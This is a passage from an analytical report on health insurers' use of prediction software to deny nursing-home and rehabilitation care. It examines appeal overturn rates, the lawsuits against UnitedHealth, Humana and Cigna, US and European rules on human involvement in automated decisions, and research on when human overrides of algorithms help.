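| Type of facility | Denial rate | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate | Denials reversed per 1,000 requests |
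|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 21 |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 84 |

Denials for skilled nursing facilities had by far the highest overturn rate, but a request for one was the least likely to lead to a denial that the insurer later reversed. Insurers denied so many requests for the other two types of facility that even a modest overturn rate affected more patients per thousand.

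### From overturn rates to error rates

Of every 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing facility, insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. Nobody appealed the other 98. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 21 of the 120 denials were wrong, or about 17 percent.

The rest depends on the denials that nobody appealed. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *v* the overturn rate and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then:

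*av* + (1 − *a*)*u* = 0.17 + 0.82*u*

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, the appeals data alone are consistent with any error rate from 17 to 99 percent. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if patients are as likely to appeal a correct denial as a wrong one. They probably aren't, because a hospital case worker who knows Medicare's rules will put more effort into a strong case. The next table shows how selectively patients and providers would have to appeal to produce 22 appeals and 21 reversals at different error rates.

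| Share of denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 120 | Wrong denials left standing | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of right denials appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 21 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 25% | 30 | 9 | 70% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 60 | 39 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 90 | 69 | 23% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 114 | 93 | 18% | 17% |

The lowest error rate is possible only if patients appeal every wrong denial, which is hard to believe of people who have just left intensive care or have no family to help. If the error rate were 50 percent, appeals would correct about a third of the wrong denials.

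An expert review of denied requests avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who appeals. The inspector general did one for a 2022 report on prior authorization across many kinds of care. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reports that the experts found that 13 percent of the denials were errors. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare does not use or demanded unnecessary documents. Others had made mistakes in manual or computerised processing.

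That 13 percent is far below the rate at which appeals overturn denials for the same broad range of care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024. In 2024, they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7 percent of the total. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

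If 13 percent of denials were wrong, as the experts found, patients would have had to appeal about 71 percent of wrong denials and under 3 percent of right ones to produce the 2024 appeal figures. A wrong denial would then be 28 times as likely to be appealed as a right one. If the same ratio held for skilled nursing facilities, about 40 percent of those denials would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it mixes different years and kinds of care, but it is well above the minimum of 17 percent and well below the overturn rate of 95 percent.

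Denial rates can mislead in a similar way. UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests in 2024, while Elevance Health denied 4.2 percent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services can have a low denial rate because most of those requests are easy to approve.

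### Why an insurer reverses its own denial

A reversal may not mean the original denial was a mistake, though all of these calculations count it as one. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from paperwork problems, such as incorrect information from doctors. If the hospital leaves out a therapist's assessment, the first reviewer may see no evidence that the patient needs skilled care. The insurer may approve the same request when the assessment arrives with the appeal.

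When an appeal succeeds because the hospital supplies a missing document, the original denial was reasonable given the file but wrong for the patient. The reviewer could often prevent such a denial by asking for the document before deciding. But asking takes time, and a reviewer who has to close a case every four minutes can save time by denying the request and leaving the hospital to appeal. The inspector general's published findings don't separate reversals based on new documents from those based on the original file, so they don't show how many of the overturned denials resulted from missing documents.

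An insurer may also reverse a denial on appeal to protect its star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes for each plan. Upholding the denial hurts the rating if the independent reviewer at the next level then rules against the insurer. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer reversing a denial to risking that ruling. The rating thus gives the insurer a reason to approve appeals quickly, but much less reason to deny fewer requests in the first place.

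UnitedHealth's results are consistent with such a policy but don't prove one. The company received 42 percent of the appeals over skilled nursing facilities and overturned 99.7 percent of them, upholding about three denials out of roughly 1,030. The other companies together overturned about 91 percent. When second reviewers overturn almost every denial, their decisions provide little information about whether a particular denial was reasonable.

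Some insurers seldom overturn their own denials. Humana overturned 14 percent of appealed denials for rehabilitation facilities, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86 percent. CVS denied 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and overturned 10 percent of the denials that patients appealed. Because an overturn rate depends on both reviews, CVS's low rate may mean that its first reviewers were unusually accurate or that its second reviewers were unusually reluctant to disagree with colleagues.

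Traditional Medicare reversed 28.7 percent of appealed denials in 2022, according to KFF. The rate ranged from 22.2 percent for certain outpatient hospital services to 63.9 percent for medical equipment and supplies. None of those services is comparable to a nursing home stay, so the contrast with Medicare Advantage is suggestive at most.

### The "90% error rate"

The best-known statistic about nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company denies care using an AI model that it knows "has a 90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this figure on their belief that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed, either in internal appeals or by administrative law judges.

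HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that this is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed. It is an overturn rate, so it has all the problems described above. The complaint also states that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures were right, appeals would have shown fewer than two in every 1,000 denials to be wrong, and we would not know how many of the rest were wrong.

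The complaint's 0.2 percent figure comes from a KFF study of plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often, although most still don't appeal.

Even an accurate error rate for denials would not show how often nH Predict's predictions are wrong. The tool also makes predictions about patients whose care the insurer continues to cover, and a fair test would have to include them. In addition, a physician signs each denial, so a reversal may reflect the physician's mistake, a missing document or a bad prediction.

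The plaintiffs' own appeals had mixed results. Glennette Kell won her first appeal to the independent organization that reviews the end of a nursing home stay, but lost the next. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry each lost appeals during two separate stays. These rulings show that reviewers outside the company didn't routinely reverse its decisions, though they don't prove that ending payment was right.

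UnitedHealth denies the allegation. It adds in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, that the figure seems to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. The inspector general has since documented an even higher rate for naviHealth, 97 percent, but that is also an overturn rate and applies only to requests for admission.

### Admission requests and nH Predict

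The inspector general's figures cannot isolate the effect of an algorithm. UnitedHealth Group says case managers stopped using nH Predict in admission reviews in May 2023, about a year before the June 2024 requests arrived.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.6 percent in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Withdrawing the tool therefore did not lead to a lasting fall in denials. The tool may never have influenced admissions much, or reviewers may have kept the habits they formed while using it. The comparison is inconclusive because new federal coverage rules took effect between the two dates and one month may not represent a year.

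naviHealth denied a far larger share of requests for long-term care hospitals (73 percent) and rehabilitation facilities (68 percent), according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, although UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either.

Decisions to end a stay are more relevant to nH Predict, because the length-of-stay targets applied to these decisions and case managers still use the tool to help schedule reviews. The inspector general did not examine them. *News to Note* (2026), a newsletter for physicians who advise hospitals on coverage, describes a set of cases in which independent organizations sided with the patient 48 percent of the time. This is much lower than the 95 percent for admissions, perhaps partly because independent reviewers have no star rating to protect.

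Still, losing about half of patients' appeals is a poor record for a first review that is supposed to consider each patient individually. The newsletter warns that neither side's data are neutral. Nursing homes also respond to payment rules, and patients in traditional Medicare most often leave on day 20, when full coverage ends and daily charges begin.

### What a successful appeal leaves unrepaired

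A patient who wins an appeal has still lost time. An initial denial delayed admission by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients paid a daily charge for the extra time in hospital. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes the inspector general's warning that patients who wait longer for rehabilitation after a brain injury tend to recover less function. Extra days in hospital also bring a risk of infections and falls.

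Even a fast reversal can come too late. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, Darlene Buckner was ready to leave hospital after triple bypass surgery in November 2023 when UnitedHealth refused to cover either a rehabilitation facility or a nursing home. She went home. A hospital case worker appealed, and the company approved the nursing home the next day. Because Buckner had already left hospital, she needed a new referral and entered the nursing home only four days after the approval. Eight days later she was back in hospital. The complaint attributes her complications to the delay, but UnitedHealth disputes that claim.

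Buckner's case would count as a success in the appeals data and would look the same as one in which the patient waited safely in a hospital bed for a day.

For a patient already in a nursing home, winning an appeal may only postpone the next denial. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which represents patients, says that insurers often issue a new termination notice soon after losing an appeal. *News to Note* mentions one patient who received a 12th notice after winning 11 appeals. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth instructs employees to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. UnitedHealth Group denies this.

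According to the complaint, notices followed one another closely in Kell's case. She entered a nursing home in August 2023 with a metal frame and four pins holding her leg still.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 14 | UnitedHealth tells Kell that coverage will end on September 16 |
| September 26 | UnitedHealth sends a second denial while her appeal is pending |
| September 27 | The independent organization rules for Kell on the first denial |
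| October 5 | UnitedHealth again tells her that it is ending coverage |
| October 10 | The organization rules against her |
| October 24 | The organization upholds its ruling |

A new notice is not necessarily an abuse, because a ruling concerns the patient's condition at the time, and people do recover. The organization changed its conclusion about Kell within two weeks, although she still could not walk. But the second denial went out before UnitedHealth had the organization's ruling on the first, so the reviewer could not have considered it.

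Repeated notices favour the insurer even if every appeal is fair. A patient with an 80 percent chance of winning each appeal has only a 33 percent chance of winning five in a row, if the results are independent. Each appeal also has a new deadline, and the insurer can stop paying after one loss or one missed deadline.

Kell paid about $10,000 for care that UnitedHealth refused to cover. When a surgeon removed the frame that November, her doctor again recommended a nursing home. She expected more denials, so she went home instead. Neither denial rates nor overturn rates include patients who give up before making a request.

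Nobody outside the insurers knows how common repeated denials are. In July 2026, the two senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients received another termination notice after winning an appeal, and how soon.

Appeals could still improve later decisions if reviewers learned from them. That is difficult when a contractor issues the denial and the insurer decides the appeal, as with naviHealth's work for other companies. The inspector general questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. Even within one company, reviewers may not learn how appeals were decided, as Debby Day said of Cigna.

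An overturn rate alone would not teach reviewers much. They would need to know whether they had overlooked something in the file, whether the hospital had sent new evidence, or whether the insurer had decided not to contest the appeal. Some insurers settle very late. KFF Health News describes a patient who lost two appeals and was about to begin a third hearing when the insurer agreed to pay. Without a ruling, the first reviewer would not learn what had gone wrong.

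The inspector general's office plans to examine a sample of case files on care after hospital stays, which could produce a direct estimate of how many denials were wrong. It has also recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor involved. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In 2026 it began a pilot to collect more detailed figures from insurers, and it expects to require them starting in 2027, but KFF doesn't expect those data to be available for several years.

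## What the law counts as a human decision

An appeal can correct a denial after the insurer issues it. Other rules govern how an insurer or public office reaches a decision, and many require a person to take part. These rules vary considerably in what the person must do, and very few mention what the person might lose by disagreeing with the software.

### Medicare and individual circumstances

American courts ruled on mechanical denials of claims long before insurers had prediction software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1986), Medicare's contractors had refused claims for physical therapy in nursing homes by applying rules of thumb to whole groups of patients. A federal court in Connecticut held that Medicare had to consider each patient's condition and need for therapy.

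nH Predict's estimate describes how long other people stayed, even though the tool takes account of the patient's age, diagnosis and physical function. An insurer could argue that the tool is not a rule of thumb because it uses these details. But in its script, naviHealth told case managers to ask why this patient would be any different, which comes close to the practice the court rejected.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide whether care is medically necessary by using Medicare's own coverage criteria and considering the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In guidance issued that February, CMS added that an algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual's records. The guidance also bars insurers from ending care on the basis of a prediction alone.

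A denial like Frances Walter's, in which the physician cited the algorithm's estimate, would now be allowed only if someone had reassessed her and considered her notes. The insurer could then still mention the estimate.

The rule covers the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it, but it does not limit caseloads or ban length-of-stay targets. An auditor can check whether a denial refers to the therapist's notes, but the file will not show whether the case manager would have extended the stay without a target to meet. In late 2024, CMS proposed a further rule on AI in Medicare Advantage, but it did not adopt the rule the following April. The proposal mainly concerned discrimination, so it would have done little about the pressures that discourage reviewers from overriding an algorithm.

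### State laws on who may deny care

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not artificial intelligence would be a weak defense under it. The act became a model for other states, and several have since passed related laws.

| State | In force since | Main requirement for denials |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A physician or other qualified clinician decides, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
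| Texas | September 2025 | The insurer may not use an automated system to make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Software may not replace the role of a health care provider in the review |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | Mid-2026 | A medical director reviews each denial, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

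Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, since an insurer needs only one reason besides the software's output. Texas has the strictest wording. Under it, if a physician reads a score and then denies the request, a court could find that the software partly made the denial, although the insurer would surely reply that the physician alone made it.

Arizona's law comes closest to addressing reviewers who defer. It applies whether the recommendation comes from a program or a nurse, so it would also cover the drafts that Debby Day's colleagues at Cigna approved by "click and close". Still, a regulator would have trouble proving that a physician had not used independent judgement. A minimum review time or a ban on productivity scores would be easier to enforce, but neither is among the requirements in the table.

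These laws also leave out many patients. States generally cannot apply their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, where the dispute over nursing home stays arose.

The federal government has tried to narrow the states' role further. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and calling for legislation to replace many of them with a national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Laws like Arizona's are also difficult to target, because a rule on who may deny medical care regulates insurance and medicine at least as much as AI.

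### A pilot that shares savings with the reviewing firms

Traditional Medicare has seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026, CMS began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run for six years. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees.

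A doctor who plans one of these treatments can either ask for approval first or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. CMS has hired a technology company for each state to handle the requests, and the companies may use AI. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not meet Medicare's criteria. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary.

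Each company receives a share of the money that Medicare saves when wasteful treatment does not go ahead, and CMS adjusts the payment for the quality of the company's work. For example, at an invented share of 10 percent, a company would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 operation that the patient then never has. If its clinician overrode the software and approved the operation, the company would earn nothing from that case.

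The clinician may not receive any of that money. But the company sets the clinician's workload and decides how to judge their performance, so its interest could influence the clinician in the same way that naviHealth's influenced its case managers. CMS could limit this by publishing how often each company's clinicians reject a proposed refusal, and by having outside experts read a random sample of refusals. Total savings would not be enough to judge the pilot, because wrongful refusals also save money.

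### Three lawsuits about a written promise

Patients who sue insurers over software have made the most progress by relying on the insurers' own documents. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the case over nH Predict, began in November 2023 and eventually included seven claims under state law. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Some of these relied on state laws that require insurers to use reasonable standards when evaluating insurance claims. A federal statute prevents states from imposing their own standards because Medicare already regulates how its private insurers make coverage decisions. The same reasoning would probably stop a Medicare Advantage patient from using SB 1120.

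Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". To rule on these claims, the court has to decide whether the company kept that promise, but not whether using nH Predict was reasonable.

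The patients also faced a rule that people must finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, which none of them had done. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement because they alleged injuries that a later payment could not repair and an appeals process that was almost impossible to finish. They said UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials and paid the few claims that reached the last stages. A judge assumes at that point in a lawsuit that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm them.

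UnitedHealth's defence is that a physician makes every denial. The patients allege that the algorithm took the physicians' place. The promise mentions neither software nor the pressures on staff. Its reference to clinical staff as well as physicians helps the company, because a case manager who refers a patient for denial because of a target is still, literally, a member of the clinical staff taking part in the decision.

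Pressure on staff matters as evidence in this case. UnitedHealth asked to begin with a narrower inquiry into whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the patients named in the suit. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the patients then asked for seven categories of records. The March 9 *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted part of their request.

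| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives and discipline | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay | The same records for all naviHealth employees |
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether the company designed it to supplant physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
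| Money | Records of the purchase of naviHealth that concern this type of care, and any projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government inquiries into the use of AI for these claims | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
| People involved | Names and contact details of the staff who took part in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same details for the whole proposed class |

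Judge Elkins reasoned that any changes in incentives, discipline and performance reviews after the company began using nH Predict were directly relevant to the patients' claims. The consequences employees face for overriding an algorithm can therefore help a court work out who really made a decision, even though neither the contract nor Medicare's rule mentions those consequences. The patients will have a stronger argument that the prediction decided the outcome if the records show that supervisors punished case managers for justified extensions, but UnitedHealth's account will look much better if supervisors routinely excused them.

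Summaries of the order can make it sound more one-sided than it was. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, written by a law firm for health care providers, describes the judge as rejecting UnitedHealth's attempts to narrow the requests. It lists performance and pay records but omits the disciplinary records and the fact that the company may withhold its source code. The firm also notes that the public will not have access to the documents, so outsiders may learn only what later filings and rulings disclose.

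UnitedHealth had until April 29 to hand over the records, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The dispute has since turned to money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that one measure of the harm is how much members overpaid for their insurance. On this theory, members paid for a review by clinicians and received something worth less.

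UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally prevents customers from claiming damages on the ground that a price filed with a regulator was too high. The patients objected that the company raised it too late, and cited an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not told the regulator about the disputed practice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Judge Elkins allowed the new defence on September 1, without deciding whether it is correct.

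If the defence succeeds, the patients could still seek compensation for the breach itself. That would probably be harder to calculate for a large group, because some patients paid for their own care, others went without it, and others never needed a nursing home.

In its September answer to the complaint, UnitedHealth Group accepted that the coverage document sets the terms of members' coverage, but denied that the case is suitable for a class action. No court has yet ruled on whether it is. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Judge Elkins later told both sides to propose new deadlines, so these dates may change.

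### Humana and Cigna

The case against Humana also concerns nH Predict. Patients allege that Humana's employees were not allowed to depart from the tool's output and that the company disciplined or dismissed those who did. One patient, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after a successful appeal.

In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed four claims against Humana to proceed: breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. Humana had argued that its coverage document was not a contract, although the document calls itself "part of our contract with you". The court wrote that the question was whether the company's use of AI broke that contract, not whether Medicare law prohibits AI. The court also wrote in one sentence that federal law displaces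 the unjust enrichment claim, but its reasoning and final order both let the claim continue.

The Kentucky court went further than the Minnesota court in separating the process from the result. Judge Tunheim, in Minnesota, thought the patients were ultimately complaining about denials of care, while the Kentucky court thought the complaint was about paying for an individual assessment and not getting one. It noted that the contract claims cover everyone who bought the insurance, including people who never filed an insurance claim. On that view, a member could suffer a loss from a sham review even if every denial was medically correct.

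The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the patients until October 15, 2026 to request class certification. Humana has until January 13, 2027 to respond, and the patients have until April to reply.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is about PxDx and the batches of denials that doctors signed in seconds. The health plans in the case are governed by the federal law on employee benefits, which requires whoever runs a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interests. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that the plan terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to use an algorithm to make that decision, and the judge disagreed.

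That promise is narrower than UnitedHealthcare's because the work of nurses or other clinical staff would not satisfy it, and this should help the patients. Cigna can still point out that a medical director signed each denial, so the case may depend on whether signing a batch of unread claims counts as making a decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna's position that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works.

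On March 31, 2025, the judge dismissed every patient's claim for unpaid benefits, as well as three patients' claims for breach of duty and unfair competition, according to Cigna (2025). Courthouse News reports that those two claims went ahead for other patients because of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. On October 30, 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026). They argued that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case, which is plausible because many of the unpaid bills are for a few hundred dollars or less.

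All three lawsuits depend on what the insurers promised. An insurer could avoid a similar lawsuit by changing its documents to say that software helps make decisions. Medicare's rule would still require the insurer to consider the individual patient, but members could no longer claim they had paid for a decision by clinicians alone.

### Europe's test of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

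Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. If the employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to count as human involvement, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

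The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

A company can also make an automated decision when another company makes the final one. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

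The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no rights under Article 22 against the agency, which could explain the score, but only against the lender, which could not.

This test is close to the idea of a de facto decision, but it does not depend on whether the score is wrong or whether the lender's staff defer to it too much. Lenders might have good reasons to follow a very accurate score, and the score could still be a decision under Article 22. Frequent agreement with the score can therefore be good evidence that the score is itself the decision.

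Under the *SCHUFA* test, a court considering nH Predict would ask how strongly physicians and case managers relied on the predicted date. A target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction would be powerful evidence of reliance. Although Article 22 does not mention the consequences of overriding an algorithm, European judges could consider them when they assess a reviewer's influence. A court might reasonably doubt that an employee who is allowed to change a result, but risks dismissal for doing so, has much authority in practice.

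In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may rely on automated decisions. Under the new wording, for instance, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

Britain has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the outcome. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such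 as health data.

The definition of meaningful involvement could matter for IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool. Whether an official's involvement is meaningful should depend partly on how often officials disagree with the tool and what happens when they do. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a government that uses such tools can also influence the legal test for their use.

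### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of the software. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The article also mentions automation bias by name, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

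Awareness alone may not help much. Wrong suggestions still misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. A reviewer may also notice an error but let it stand if they expect a reprimand for correcting it.

Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time per case and protection from penalties for justified overrides. The Act does not specify either, so an employer could also interpret "support" as little more than a manual and a helpline.

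The Act's list of high-risk uses covers public authorities' decisions on benefits and health services, and private health insurers' risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer's tool for deciding when to stop paying for a nursing home stay does not clearly fit either category.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date for uses on this list to December 2027.

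### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that many such policies do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence in experiments on automated advice that people can do what these policies expect.

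Green's second criticism is that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by saying that a person always decides, which may satisfy legislators and the public even if nobody has tested whether that person catches errors. If something goes wrong, the employee who approved the result takes the blame and becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. UnitedHealth similarly answered critics of nH Predict by saying that only physicians deny care, though Green was writing about governments.

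Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before relying on human oversight. The agency would have to show that the software suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case for the software. For a tool that predicts nursing home stays, the evidence on oversight could come from an experiment in which reviewers decide real files with and without the prediction, under their usual caseloads and targets.

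In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person, who can also explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or keep a system running when the software fails. They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what the role requires, and they want laws to state the person's purpose and provide for it. Their point about other purposes is a fair limit on Green's argument, but it offers little help to insurers and agencies that present the reviewer specifically as a protection against wrong decisions.

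Other researchers think the law could require better oversight instead of giving up on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that an overseer needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that suit the role. Pressure against overriding mainly affects the overseer's intentions. A case manager with a length-of-stay target may know that a patient needs another week and have the power to authorise it, but the target gives the manager a reason to want the stay to end. A rule based on these conditions could require employers to disclose their targets and disciplinary policies to a regulator.

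Green's proposal could become a formality too. An agency that wants a particular tool can commission a small study with volunteers who have plenty of time and nothing to lose, much like most experiments on automation bias. The results would be weak evidence of how employees with 27 patients each would perform. The proposal would be more convincing if it required agencies to repeat the test with their actual staff once the tool was in use.

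Green objects to agencies using a person's presence as proof that an algorithm is safe. An agency that removes the person still has to prove the algorithm is safe, so Green's criticism doesn't justify taking away reviewers' powers. Australia took those powers away for home care funding, and people with wrong results then had to ask the department for a review.

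## When overrides help, and which designs improve them

Australia's ban on overrides would be easier to defend if assessors' overrides usually made decisions worse. Nobody has measured this for home care funding, but economists have measured it for bail decisions, and their results strongly support making overrides harder.

### The case for discouraging overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge could override for any reason. Judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

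By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. To separate poor predictions from simple leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 83 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 83 percent with the lowest scores. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, the researchers estimated it from the decisions of more lenient judges, since the court assigned cases almost at random.

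On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. A flat override cost would probably have improved this court's decisions on average.

Making every override costly would also have been a crude remedy, because it would have discouraged good overrides along with bad ones. The best tenth of judges beat the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar on paper. Exempting only the skilled judges would have been difficult because, even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

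Discretion can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. One score was used to recommend which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could safely stay out of prison or jail. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 working paper). Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

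But some overrides in Virginia reflected a different aim rather than a mistake. Young people reoffend more often, so the score counts youth as a risk, while courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After the score was introduced, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 percentage points. According to the 2024 version, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing, which can't be determined from a risk score.

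*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence against free overrides. It pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, the person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was the stronger, and 0.46 better than the person when the person was.

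Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one experiment, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

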